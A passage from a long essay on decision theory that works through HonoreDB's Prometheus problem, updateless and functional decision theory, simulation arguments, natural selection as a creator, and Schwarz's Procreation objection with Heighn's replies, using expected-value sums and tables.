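On the other side, a commenter who said they understood UDT poorly tried to apply it and concluded that the agent should take both boxes. They used a common statement of the theory: find every copy of yourself, across all possible worlds, that faces this decision, and choose whatever gives those copies the largest total utility, weighting each world by its probability. Copies that Prometheus never made don't face the decision and get nothing either way, while every copy that exists gets $200 by taking both boxes and $100 by taking one. The commenter contrasted this with "counterfactual mugging", in which a predictor tosses a coin, asks the agent for money if it lands tails, and pays her a larger sum on heads if it predicts that she would pay on tails. There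 the agent exists however the coin lands, so one version of her gains from the other's payment.

This argument holds the number of existing copies fixed, but the policy is supposed to affect that number. Out of 100 blueprints, the one-box policy gives 90 people *V* + $100 each, and the two-box policy gives 10 people *V* + $200 each. The totals are 90*V* + $9,000 and 10*V* + $2,000, so a rule that adds up utility favours one box for anyone with a positive *V*, while a rule that averages over the people who exist favours two. Another participant summarised this by saying that total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of welfare, should take one box, and average utilitarians, who want the highest welfare per person, should take both. The commenter who had argued for two boxes also came to suspect a mistake, because the same reasoning seemed to recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's original game.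 They remained unsure whether refusing to update on one's own existence was coherent.

Another defence of taking two boxes concerns why anyone would be updateless. One participant suggested that a programmer who builds an AI to follow UDT does so because they care about all the situations the AI might end up in. The AI exists in every one of those situations, so it loses nothing by assuming its existence from the start. This is fair as far as the programmer's purposes go, but Prometheus makes his selection before the programmer's starting point. An agent that starts from "I exist" has therefore already made one update, even if it makes no others.

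Read literally, UDT requires an agent to follow the policy that looked best before she learned which situation she was in, and her own existence is one of the things she has learned. One-boxing therefore seems more faithful to the theory, but the two-boxers have found a case where following UDT is hard to motivate. Some defenders of one-boxing try to supply a motive by supposing that many universes exist and that the agent's policy determines how many of them contain somebody like her. Her choice then matters to more people than the one in front of the boxes. One participant replied that they did not care about existing less frequently, and it isn't obvious what would show them to be wrong.

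### Raising the price

A hundred dollars is little enough that a person might leave Box A alone to be safe, as one commenter proposed to do rather than "tangle with the gods". Katsaris removed this option by raising the stakes. In his version, people choose between a horrible self-mutilation and a million dollars, and Prometheus created only those he expected to choose the mutilation.

Leave the million out at first, and let *C* be the cost of what Prometheus wants, also in dollars. The policies are worth:

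- Bear the cost: 0.9 × (*V* − *C*)
- Refuse: 0.1 × *V*

Bearing the cost is the better policy only if *V* is more than 1.125*C*. Adding a million dollars for those who refuse raises the threshold by $125,000. So a woman who values existing at $5 million, and who would need $4 million to accept mutilation, should adopt the policy of mutilating herself, which is worth $900,000, against $600,000 for refusing. If she is an updateless agent, she will follow that policy even after finding herself alive and unharmed, with a million dollars on offer for refusing.

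How much the policy demands depends on how well Prometheus predicts:

| Prometheus's accuracy | Leave $100 behind if *V* is more than | Bear a cost *C* if *V* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −$98.98 | 1.01*C* |
| 90% | −$87.50 | 1.125*C* |
| 60% | $100 | 3*C* |
| 51% | $2,350 | 25.5*C* |

With a weak predictor, a follower of UDT will refuse any loss greater than a small fraction of *V*, the value of her existence to her. As the predictor approaches perfection, the largest loss she will accept approaches *V* itself. She should refuse a demand that would make her life worse than nothing, but she must accept almost anything short of that.

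Katsaris supposed an accuracy of 99.99%, so that for every person like him who took the money, about 10,000 would choose to mutilate themselves. He thought this irrelevant because he already knew that he was the sort who would take the money, and his concern was with himself. He also pointed out that parents could easily take the god's place. Suppose a woman had a child because she was 99.9% certain that the child would grow up to support the Boston Celtics. The argument seems to imply that if the child values his existence, he must support them, even if he hates both the team and his mother. Katsaris called this an imaginary debt to one's ancestors.

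A follower of UDT can reply that she gives up the money because that policy has the best expected result, not because she owes Prometheus anything. Her position is still harder to defend than it was with MacAskill's bomb, where almost everyone who followed the policy lost nothing. With Prometheus, everyone who exists and follows the policy gives up money. In exchange they have their lives, which each of them would still have if she broke the policy now.

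The calculations also assume that Prometheus's terms are fixed. One commenter thought that people as a group would do better to refuse, since a creator who expected refusal would have no reason to attach horrible conditions. This could be right if the creator wants to make people anyway and demands as much as he thinks they will accept. A policy of refusing harsh terms may then bring milder ones, and UDT itself would recommend that policy. Refusing doesn't help against a creator who would rather make nobody than make someone disobedient. HonoreDB saw in the argument a possible "marvelous hack" for building an AI that wants to carry out its creators' intentions. The hack would work only on an AI that was already updateless about its own existence. An AI that followed CDT or EDT would note that it was already running and do as it liked.

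### How Prometheus makes his forecast

HonoreDB writes only that Prometheus "guessed", and under some theories the right choice depends on how he guessed. If he worked out from the blueprint how the grown woman would reason, he was running her decision procedure in his head, and under FDT she should take one box. But he had only an embryo as evidence. One commenter observed that if he relied on hard-wired factors such as genes, the case looks like the smoking lesion, where under FDT the agent should smoke. By the same logic, she should take both boxes.

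The cruder kind of forecast can be quite accurate. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians, who are mostly Protestant and have all read *Peer Gynt*, and Italians, who are mostly Catholic and have all read *The Divine Comedy*. A predictor in this town gets people's choices in Newcomb's problem right 80% of the time, perhaps using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that a contestant there should take both boxes. Something in her background has influenced both her choice and the records the predictor used, though she doesn't know what. Whatever it was, if she found out, she would see that taking both boxes was right, just as smoking is right for someone who knows how the lesion works. Since this holds for every possible explanation, he thinks it also holds when she doesn't know which explanation is true.

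A determined follower of EDT will resist that last step, for the reason Ahmed gives about the genetic test, but she doesn't need to in the Prometheus problem, because she already recommends taking both boxes. The step matters more for followers of FDT, because the figures of 90% and 10% in the policy sums assume that the agent's policy determines what Prometheus expects of her. If he merely noticed that people with a certain gene usually take one box, the figures reflect a correlation, and a woman who reasons her way to taking one box doesn't give herself the gene. An accuracy of 90% is therefore not enough information to work out what FDT recommends.

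### Whether the chooser might be the simulation

Neal thinks that a predictor who is right 9,999 times in 10,000 would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail, along with the room she is sitting in. People's choices sometimes depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation, and the predictor can't foresee such events by sorting people into categories. If a detailed simulation of a mind is conscious, someone deliberating in front of the boxes can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation.

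The idea has occurred to several people independently. Aaronson proposed it in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, as a way to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. Neal's 2006 paper *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* contains a short version and a note that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on the subject some twenty years earlier. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer work through the arithmetic for Newcomb's problem in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). Suppose the contestant thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or real. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, and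 a follower of CDT can accept this calculation.

Several readers of HonoreDB's post applied the idea to Prometheus. Perhaps he tests each blueprint by simulating the person it would become and putting her in front of two simulated boxes. One reader said that the problem made sense to them only when they stopped thinking "Prometheus created me" and started thinking "Prometheus may be deciding right now whether to create me". With one simulation and even odds, and leaving out the money that the new person will collect, taking one box is better than taking both by:

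0.5 × *V* − 0.5 × $100

This is positive if *V* is more than $100. The reason for taking one box is now causal, because a simulated woman who leaves Box A alone causes someone to be created. Cooper and colleagues point out that this differs from what followers of FDT have in mind. FDT holds that a single choice settles both the forecast and what happens at the real boxes, whereas on the simulation view the agent controls only one of these and doesn't know which.

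Even odds are a simplification, and the right odds depend on how one counts copies. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On tails she simulates the contestant and bases her prediction on the result, and on heads she decides at random whether to fill the box. A "halfer" reasons that she would have faced the boxes however the coin landed, so she has learned nothing about the toss. She gives tails a probability of one half and splits that equally between being the simulation and being the real contestant, which makes her chance of being simulated one in four. A "thirder" counts one chooser if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so she puts her chance of being the simulation at one in three. In Prometheus's case, these odds would raise the required *V* from $100 to $300 for a halfer or $200 for a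 thirder, which makes little difference to anyone who is glad to be alive.

When existence is at stake, the number of real people depends on what the simulated ones do. One can model a Prometheus who is right 90% of the time as simulating 80 of every 100 blueprints and tossing a coin for the other 20. If all 100 blueprints are of people who take one box, there will be 80 simulations and 90 created people, so a thirder of this type should think herself slightly more likely to be real than simulated. If all 100 are of people who take both, there will be 80 simulations but only 10 created people. A woman who fully expects to take both boxes should then conclude, at odds of eight to one, that she is a simulation and is about to prevent a creation for the sake of $100 that isn't real. On these odds, one box is better for her if *V* is more than $12.50, so a follower of CDT who counts this way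 and expects to take both boxes would then have reason to take only one.

Cooper and colleagues build on a general result of this kind by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. If all the forecasting works through exact copies of the agent, the policy that looks best in advance is always one that a thirder who follows CDT can consistently carry out. But other policies can pass the same test. In one of their examples, CDT also permits the policy with the lowest expected payoff.

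A larger assumption is that the simulated woman cares about more than herself. The money in her boxes is worthless, and Prometheus will presumably switch her off once he has his answer, whatever it is. If she cares only about herself, she has no reason to care whether he creates the real woman. Neal says openly in his 2006 paper that the argument needs the simulated person to have sympathy for the real one, or to have planned all along to give the money to charity. Aaronson likewise told a reader that he was assuming the simulated "you" wants the real "you" to earn as much as possible.

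That assumption is easier to grant in Newcomb's problem than here. The contestant's simulation has the contestant's memories and might think of the money as going to her. Prometheus's simulation would be helping to create someone who has never existed and who will begin as an embryo, with none of the simulation's memories. In the policy sums, *V* was the value the agent placed on her own existence, but in the simulation argument it is the value she places on the existence of someone else very like her. Some people would value that highly. One participant in the discussion accepted that the argument worked for such people but said he would still take both boxes, because he didn't mind his simulation being turned off.

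The argument also conflicts with HonoreDB's stipulation that Omega is trustworthy and tells the chooser that Prometheus created her. If she may be a simulation, the Omega she hears may be simulated too, and what he tells her may be false. Neal raises the same worry about Newcomb's problem, where the contestant is supposed to know that the money is already in place before she decides. He concludes that if the rules of the problem forbid simulation, near-perfect prediction is impossible, and if they allow it, one-boxing may be correct and CDT recommends it.

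It is also doubtful that prediction requires a simulation with anybody inside it. Aaronson thinks it does, because a person can base her choice on anything she likes. She might count the letters in the names of a summer camp, a counsellor and a chocolate bar, and take one box because the total is odd. Aaronson concludes that a predictor who can follow that can follow everything else about her. A reader objected that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain, and that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether the contestant knew and accepted it. The post *notes on can you control the past* illustrates the doubt with "Omicron", a little sister of Omega who has no idea what you would draw if someone gave you a pencil but can easily tell whether you will take one box. She runs your way of deciding on a simple version of the problem, without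 simulating a person who has felt the wind on her face.

A full simulation would be much harder for Prometheus than for Newcomb's predictor, who can in principle scan an adult brain and run it forward for an hour. Prometheus has a blueprint for an embryo, so he would have to simulate a whole childhood, including everyone in it, before he could simulate the choice between the boxes. A god might do that, but an accuracy of 90% gives the chooser little reason to think that he did. If he instead used a method like Omicron's, his prediction involved no one who could wonder whether she was real, so a woman who is wondering can infer that Prometheus has already created her. She should then take both boxes under CDT but still take one under FDT, because Prometheus ran her decision procedure even though he did not simulate her.

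## Natural selection as the creator

HonoreDB uses the Prometheus story to set up a second argument, about real people. Natural selection has had an effect similar to that of Prometheus comparing blueprints with a forecast. Everyone alive carries genes that helped their ancestors have children. HonoreDB personifies natural selection as "Azathoth", a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, and describes a bargain in which Azathoth creates you and you leave as many descendants as you can in exchange. Anyone who takes one box in the Prometheus story because she values existing seems bound to keep her side of this bargain too.

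The argument draws on the way people explain things by their purposes. We say that a knife has a handle so that you can hold it without cutting yourself. Taken literally, this explains the handle by something that happens after the knife is made. Most of us take it as shorthand for a longer story about designers who keep the designs that work. HonoreDB claims that a one-boxer has to take such explanations more literally, since she already says that the box contains a million dollars because she is going to leave the other box behind. By the same reasoning, she exists because she is going to have lots of children.

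The conclusion is unpleasant, since cheating, rape and murder have sometimes helped people leave more descendants. HonoreDB infers that a one-boxer should weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else she values, and should make limited sacrifices to Azathoth. But HonoreDB offers the argument as a trap, and ends the post by pleading with readers to refute it.

### Selection works on ancestors

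Many readers replied that natural selection doesn't forecast anything, whereas Prometheus judged each person in advance. Selection makes genes rarer when their carriers leave few descendants, so a woman's childlessness makes no difference to it until she has already lived. Her choice does affect, by ordinary causation, how many people like her will exist in future. That gives her a reason to have children only if she wants there to be more such people.

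HonoreDB thought it shouldn't matter that the process has no mind. If a physical law decided whether money went into the boxes, people who refused to "negotiate" with the law would still end up poor. In the comments, HonoreDB added a version in which Omega finds the past player who most resembles you, instead of making a prediction, and fills the box if that player took one box.

This is a fair model of parents and children, and one commenter used it to show where the argument fails. Start with an ordinary Newcomb predictor who is right 95% of the time:

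- One box: 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $0 = $950,000
- Two boxes: 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

The sums are the same if the predictor just copies the choice of the most similar past player, provided that your choice matches that player's 95% of the time. Now suppose that the past players are your parents, that taking one box stands for having children, and that the million stands for your existence. You still resemble your parents 95% of the time. But you know what they chose, because you are here. The box is therefore certain to be full:

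- One box: $1,000,000
- Two boxes: $1,001,000

Out of 100 people with such parents, 95 will take one box and the other five will leave with an extra $1,000. The resemblance mattered in the first pair of sums because your choice was evidence about something you didn't know, but here you already know everything it could be evidence of.

Another commenter explained why a resemblance this strong can still be irrelevant. In the commenter's example, a predictor fills the second box for everyone in the world, and the first box contains a white elephant. Most people would pay to avoid owning the elephant, but you would value it at $1,000. The predictor expects everyone to leave the elephant and is nearly always right, but for a reason that doesn't apply to you. Similarly, most people have children because they want them, so the prediction "people have children" can be very accurate without taking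 account of how anyone reasons.

HonoreDB objected that "I already know I exist" would also justify taking both boxes when they are transparent. This is correct and limits what the calculation proves. Followers of CDT and EDT can still use this reply, since they take both transparent boxes anyway. Followers of UDT don't update on their own existence, so they need a different reply.

### Ancestors who never met the argument

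Their best reply is that their ancestors' choices did not depend on their own reasoning now. A woman who has an extra child because of HonoreDB's post is responding to an argument from 2011. Her great-grandparents had children for other reasons, and would have had them whatever she concluded. One commenter compared her to a person who thinks of a wonderful product, goes to the market to buy it, and finds that nobody has thought of selling it.

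The same commenter described a planet on which the bargain might hold. Conditions there stay almost unchanged for an unimaginable number of generations. Every few generations the environment resets completely and only spores survive, so nobody can leave a message or build up any technology. Each generation could then consider the argument for the first time in the same circumstances as its ancestors, and an inhabitant would have some reason to think that her ancestors had made the same decision she was about to make. Human circumstances change far too quickly for people to draw this conclusion about their own ancestors.

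HonoreDB had tried to block this reply by describing the choice more abstractly, arguing that people have always been able to think themselves out of having children and that morality has probably always conflicted with the interests of one's kin. This makes the ancestors' situation look more like ours, but only by leaving out the reasoning that was supposed to connect us to them. A medieval woman deciding whether to enter a convent, for example, was not considering whether to have children in order to have existed.

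There might be some connection. One participant conceded that a person who acts on very simple considerations, which her ancestors also acted on, might have a little of this odd control over the past, but thought such cases would be rare because human minds are so complicated. Another, who recommended UDT for the transparent boxes, guessed that it gives the same advice as standard decision theory about most human choices, including whether to vote or have children, because ordinary people's reasoning is only weakly linked in the relevant way. This participant didn't know how to do the calculation.

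The argument could become stronger if people believed it. If many generations had extra children because of it, their descendants really would have ancestors who had gone through the same reasoning. One reader concluded that spreading the argument might harm those descendants by forcing them to take it seriously. Another pointed out that no generation has a good reason to start the practice, so it could begin only by mistake.

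### The smoking lesion

We share genes with our ancestors even if they never considered the argument. A woman's decision about children is some evidence about her genes, which had some influence on whether her ancestors reproduced. One commenter argued that the evolutionary case therefore has the form of the smoking lesion rather than Newcomb's problem. Genes that incline people to put their principles before reproduction correspond to the lesion, acting on those principles corresponds to smoking, and a smaller chance of having been born corresponds to cancer. A theory such as FDT, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but smoking in the lesion case, would then also recommend acting on those principles in the Azathoth case.

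The lesion problem resembles a story that tobacco companies once promoted. As Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts, it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers got cancer much more often than non-smokers. The companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke, and they assumed that anyone who believed this would go on smoking. EDT seems to recommend giving up all the same. In Schwarz's example, smoking is worth 1 to the agent and getting cancer costs her 10. She thinks her chance of cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't, purely because of what smoking would reveal about her genes:

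- Smoke: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Abstain: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

These are the same figures she would use if smoking caused the disease.

The tickle defence changes these sums. If her craving already puts her chance of cancer at *p*, smoking is worth 1 − 10*p* and abstaining is worth −10*p*, so smoking is better by 1 whatever *p* is. A commenter on *The smoking lesion doesn’t really distinguish EDT from CDT* observed that people who discuss the problem disagree about whether she can check for the craving.

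A woman deciding whether to have children can reason in the same way. Once she knows how much she wants them, she learns little more about her genes by deciding against them. She is also better placed than the smoker, who still doesn't know whether she will get cancer. She is more like a smoker whose doctors have already ruled it out.

Some readers thought the comparison with the lesion was too hasty. A lesion that produces a craving leaves the smoker free to decide what to do about it, but genes might shape the whole process of deciding. One reader imagined a gene, G, that affects how its carriers reason about having children. If G leads them to decide against it, the ancestors who carried G would have done the same, and the person now deliberating would never have been born. Another participant answered that this is false of anyone who exists because, whatever G does to her, the ancestors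 who passed it on to her did reproduce.

Commenters also questioned how much genes could determine. One suggested that genes influence sex drive and the pursuit of status, but act too imprecisely to determine whether somebody uses contraception. Another argued that following a decision theory against one's instincts removes the influence of one's genes, unless there are genes for adopting that theory.

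The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a version of the tickle defence that covers even a gene like G. Huttegger (2023) sets out the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells assumed that a hidden cause can influence a rational person's choice only by giving her certain beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause. Her knowledge of her own attitudes is a "metatickle", which takes the place of the noticeable craving in the argument.

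Brian Skyrms found a gap in this argument. On his model of deliberation, a person facing Newcomb's problem starts to lean towards taking one box, because that would be good news. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her choice becomes weaker evidence about the contents, and taking one box becomes less attractive. She can get stuck when the two options look equally good, almost sure that she will take one box, while her choice is still some evidence about the contents. Huttegger replies that a tie is no reason to stop deliberating while there is still something to learn. If she goes on examining her attitudes until her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, she ends up taking both boxes. He thinks EDT and CDT can still conflict, but only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

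Yudkowsky and Soares note that Eells's argument also turns followers of EDT into two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Someone who adopted EDT to win Newcomb's million therefore can't use the argument against Azathoth without giving up the million. But she doesn't need it here, because she already knows that she was born.

### Where correlation becomes prediction

FDT relies on a real difference between a predictor and a lesion, which MacAskill (2019) doubts in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Or she might paint the transparent box green, the contestant's favourite colour, knowing he will struggle to leave it. These methods could beat chance without reproducing anyone's reasoning, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes, even though the case for taking one never seemed to depend on how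 the predictor worked.

MacAskill then describes a series of cases. In the first, a physical cause, S, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in it. No one predicts anything, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. Next, another agent looks at S and puts the money in if S is of the right kind. At first this agent has no idea what she is doing, then she understands a little, and eventually she is a full predictor. In a second series, S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. Somewhere along the way FDT switches from two boxes to one, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

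A forum writer called Heighn answered him in two posts, *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* and *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. Heighn argues that adding an agent who merely looks at S changes nothing, because she doesn't compute the contestant's decision function. In Heighn's view, the contestant should take both boxes, and should do the same if the predictor bases its prediction on nationality, because only a shared function matters, whether or not whatever computes it counts as an agent. Heighn adds that a tiny change can reasonably alter the right choice, as when a predictor's accuracy falls just below the level at which taking one box has the higher expected payoff.

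This deals well with the agent who only reads S. It is less convincing about the second series, because a cause that becomes complicated enough to model the contestant's deliberation must at some point start to share his function. The comparison with accuracy helps if sharing a function is a matter of degree. The two options would then be worth the same at the point where the advice changes, and an agent slightly on the wrong side of that point would not lose much.

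The harder part of MacAskill's challenge is whether there are such degrees, or even a fact to measure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two machines compute different functions if the minus sign means the same in both places, but the same function if foreigners use it to mark positive numbers. He concludes that whether they compute the same function depends on how people interpret the display. Heighn replies that the foreign machine works out our answer and then changes the sign, so the two share part of their computation however people interpret the symbols. A reader asked why one couldn't equally say that our calculator works out the foreign answer and removes the sign. Without a settled way to identify shared functions, FDT's advice is clear at the two ends of the series but uncertain in the middle.

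Natural selection is much like the lesion, since it doesn't model a person's deliberation. But its results did pass through ancestors who deliberated, so a follower of UDT might think a person's existence depends at least slightly on their policy. Let *s* be the share of people with a policy of having children who would never have existed under the opposite policy, and let *C* be their net loss from having children. For each person with that policy, having children is worth *V* − *C*, while refusing would be worth (1 − *s*) × *V* on average. Having children is therefore the better policy only if *C* is less than *s* × *V*. When Prometheus is right 90% of the time, *s* is eight ninths, which is why he can demand so much. If *s* is one in a million for natural selection, a woman who values existing at $5 million should have children only if her net loss is less than $5. That limit would be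 much higher if she knew that her own father had reasoned exactly as she does.

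## Procreation: a father who faced the same choice

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz describes a woman deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her life miserable, but she values existing highly, even if she is miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably have had none, and she would probably not exist. Under FDT, then, she should have children. Under CDT and EDT she should not, because nothing she does now can undo her birth (CDT) and she already knows that she was born (EDT).

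Schwarz calls the case Procreation. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and he offers the case as an objection to their theory. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn accepts that FDT has this implication and puts figures on it. A life without children is worth $1,000,000 to the woman and a life with them $100,000. Her chance of existing is 99% if FDT recommends having children and 1% if it doesn't:

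- Have children: 0.99 × $100,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $99,000
- Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

A woman who follows CDT treats her father's decision as settled, so she compares $100,000 with $1,000,000 and refuses. Heighn writes that she makes $990,000 more than the follower of FDT, but the difference between $1,000,000 and $99,000 is $901,000.

FDT's verdict depends on how likely the woman thinks it is that her father faced the same choice and did what FDT recommended. Call this probability *r*, and suppose that otherwise he would have had children anyway. Having children is then worth $100,000 to her and refusing is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000, so under FDT she should have them only if *r* is above 90%. Schwarz says only that there is a "significant probability" that she would not have existed, which would not be enough on Heighn's figures. But he can make having children less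 miserable. If a life with children is worth $800,000, *r* need only be above 20%.

### Supposing that the theory itself were different

Schwarz also rejects FDT's advice in the familiar cases, but there he can see a point in being the sort of agent who follows it. Blackmailers tend not to target people they expect to refuse, so an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life might build one that refuses. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count such effects, provided they result from the agent's own dispositions.

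The woman's dispositions did not affect her father, who made no forecast of what she would do. An engineer who designed her would gain nothing by having her follow FDT, because her father's choice would be the same whatever theory she followed. To reach FDT's recommendation, she must suppose that FDT gives different advice to everyone who has ever followed it, including her father. Schwarz later commented that he couldn't see even a meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here than followers of CDT.

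A reader of Schwarz's post suggested a smaller example of the same thing, which Schwarz restated. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him, she had read the paper on FDT, worked out that it would recommend returning the $9, and was so amused that she paid him the full $20. She also convinces him that she would have paid him only $10 if she had worked out that FDT recommended keeping the money. Fred follows FDT, so he compares ending up with $11 and ending up with $10, and he hands over the $9, although he has $20 in his wallet and Alice can't make him pay. The reader added that Alice need not know that Fred follows FDT, because she was responding to the theory and not to him.

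Schwarz asks why FDT needs such a sweeping supposition. The agent could suppose instead that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in her present situation. That could be true, whereas a mathematical function could not have a different output. The change would also seem to avoid the trouble in Procreation, because the woman's father didn't respond to the kind of person his daughter would become. The stranded traveller would still have a reason to pay, since the driver does respond to the kind of person she is. A possible drawback is that the psychological twins may no longer cooperate, because neither twin's character produces the other's.

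### Whether Procreation is a fair test

Heighn's main defence is that Procreation gives the two theories different problems. A follower of FDT shares her father's theory, so her chance of existing seems to depend on what that theory recommends. A follower of CDT can choose not to procreate without implying anything about her father, because he followed a different theory. Heighn compares the objection to criticising CDT because EDT earns more in Newcomb's problem than CDT earns in Parfit's hitchhiker.

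To show that the same trick can be used against CDT, Heighn makes the father a follower of CDT, who is then very unlikely to have had children. Heighn says that daughters who follow FDT refuse and live happily, while daughters who follow CDT refuse and almost certainly never exist. But both kinds of daughter have the same kind of father, so if one is unlikely to exist, the other is too.

The table below compares the four combinations by each daughter's expected value before her father has decided, supposing that he acts against his theory's advice 1% of the time and that FDT advises him to have children.

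| | Father follows FDT | Father follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter follows FDT | $99,000 (she has children) | $10,000 (she refuses) |
| Daughter follows CDT | $990,000 (she refuses) | $10,000 (she refuses) |

In Schwarz's case, both daughters have fathers who follow FDT, and the daughter who follows CDT does better than the other by $891,000. In Heighn's reversed case, the fathers follow CDT and the daughters do equally well, so it isn't a mirror image of the original.

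Heighn also proposes a revised case, Procreation*, in which the father followed whatever decision procedure the daughter follows. Heighn's earlier post, *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, gave another version, in which they share a decision theory. This compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. FDT now comes out ahead, $99,000 to $10,000, because its followers have children and live miserably, while followers of CDT mostly never exist.

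We can judge the two versions by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard for a fair problem, which requires that the agent's beliefs are accurate and that the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. This excludes problems that reward or punish people for how they reach a decision, like the one with the alphabetical rule. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. Heighn seems right that Procreation is unfair by this standard, because a woman who refuses because she follows FDT would probably not have existed, whereas a woman who refuses because she follows CDT probably would have, even though they do the same thing.

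Procreation* removes this asymmetry, but it also changes what is being compared. Any daughter who exists to make the choice is $900,000 better off if she refuses. FDT's $89,000 advantage comes entirely from the fathers, since those who follow FDT are much more likely to have daughters. The result shows that it is better to come from a family that follows FDT, but not that a member of such a family should keep following it.

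Yudkowsky and Soares met a similar difficulty. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT. Fiona is bound to lose, while Carl, who follows CDT, may win. They suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of him. But they admit that they have no general, principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into one that is unfair to another. Heighn's revision of Procreation is this sort of conversion, with fathers in place of copies.

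Schwarz doubts that there is any neutral standard of fairness. If a problem is fair only when the outcome depends on nothing but what the agent does, we need to know what sort of dependence counts. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do better than FDT. A follower of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because what the contestant gets depends partly on the contents of a box that he can't affect. Schwarz also imagines a demon who rewards people for being disposed to take both of Newcomb's boxes, and he thinks this is no less fair than the predictor's rewarding the opposite disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude the demon because it responds to a choice in a different problem, but to Schwarz the restriction to "the dilemma at hand" looks tailored to FDT.

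A commenter on Heighn's earlier post made a similar point by quoting the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, who thinks that agreeing on how to measure performance is probably as hard as agreeing on a decision theory. Heighn replied that the utilities stated in each problem are the measure. In Procreation, both sides accept the utilities but disagree about which people to compare, as in the argument from riches.

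The complaint about fairness also doesn't answer part of Schwarz's objection. It explains why followers of FDT do worse than followers of CDT in his example, but he also thinks that FDT's advice is bad for the woman who receives it. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger omnizoid argued that nobody is punishing her for following FDT, and that she could do better by following CDT and remaining childless. Heighn answered in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that following CDT wasn't an option for her, since she could only have children or refuse. That is true, but if she refused, she would be alive and much happier.

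### The first ancestor

If the father faced exactly the same choice, he too had reason to believe that his own father had faced it, and so on back through the family. Everyone in this family is supposed to have followed the argument, unlike the ancestors discussed in connection with natural selection, who had never met it. A reader of Schwarz's post objected in 2019 that such a family line can't get started. The first person in it didn't owe his existence to an earlier follower of FDT, so he would have had only the misery to consider. He would have decided against having children, and none of his descendants would exist. The reader concluded that no follower of FDT could ever face the problem.

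In 2022, another reader placed the difficulty one generation earlier. The daughter has a reason to have children because her existence is at stake, but her father's existence did not depend on the choice the way hers does. He would therefore have refused to have children. Since he did have her, something about his situation must have been different, and that difference breaks the link between his decision and hers.

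Schwarz told the first reader that he never meant the case to be deterministic, and that people may act against their theory's advice, so somebody can have a child by mistake. He told the second that he had written only that the daughter has "reason to believe" her father faced the same choice, and that she might be wrong. He added that CDT and EDT handle the case without paradox, and that he would accept correction about FDT if somebody showed him how to apply it properly.

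These replies save the case only if people don't know their place in the line. Suppose they do know it. Under FDT, the first man should refuse to have children. If he has a daughter by mistake, she knows that his problem was different from hers and that FDT recommended that he not have children. What FDT recommends to her didn't affect whether she was born, so she should refuse too, and the same reasoning applies to any child she has by mistake.

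Even this assumes that the advice to the first man stays the same when his daughter imagines FDT giving her different advice. Schwarz complains in his referee's report that Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether it would. If his advice could change, she might have to do one thing because of the advantages of someone else doing another in a different situation.

Now suppose the line could run to 20 generations and nobody knows their place in it. If everyone has children, 19 out of 20 people have a father who faced the same choice, so each person can correctly be 95% confident that their father did. Someone who chooses a policy before learning their place has a one in 20 chance of being first. If everyone refuses, only the first person exists, so the policy is worth 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $50,000. If everyone has children, all 20 exist, and the policy is worth $100,000. The two policies would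 tie at ten generations. In a longer line, having children is the better policy, even though the first person, who doesn't know he is first, gets nothing in return for it.

The regress therefore rules out a family in which everyone knows that the previous generation faced exactly the same choice. It still allows a family in which people only have good reason to believe this, which is all Schwarz claimed. But such a family would be odd, and ordinary people know enough about how their parents and grandparents came to have children to be sure they don't belong to one.

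### A creator who wants people to cut off their legs

In the exchange over Procreation, omnizoid described a simpler case, in which an agent creates people who are very likely to cut off their own legs once they exist, even though doing so doesn't benefit them. Heighn thought the description was incomplete and restated it with three conditions. The creator can predict almost perfectly whether people will cut off their legs. It creates only those it expects to do so. Everyone would rather have legs than not, but would rather exist without legs than not exist.

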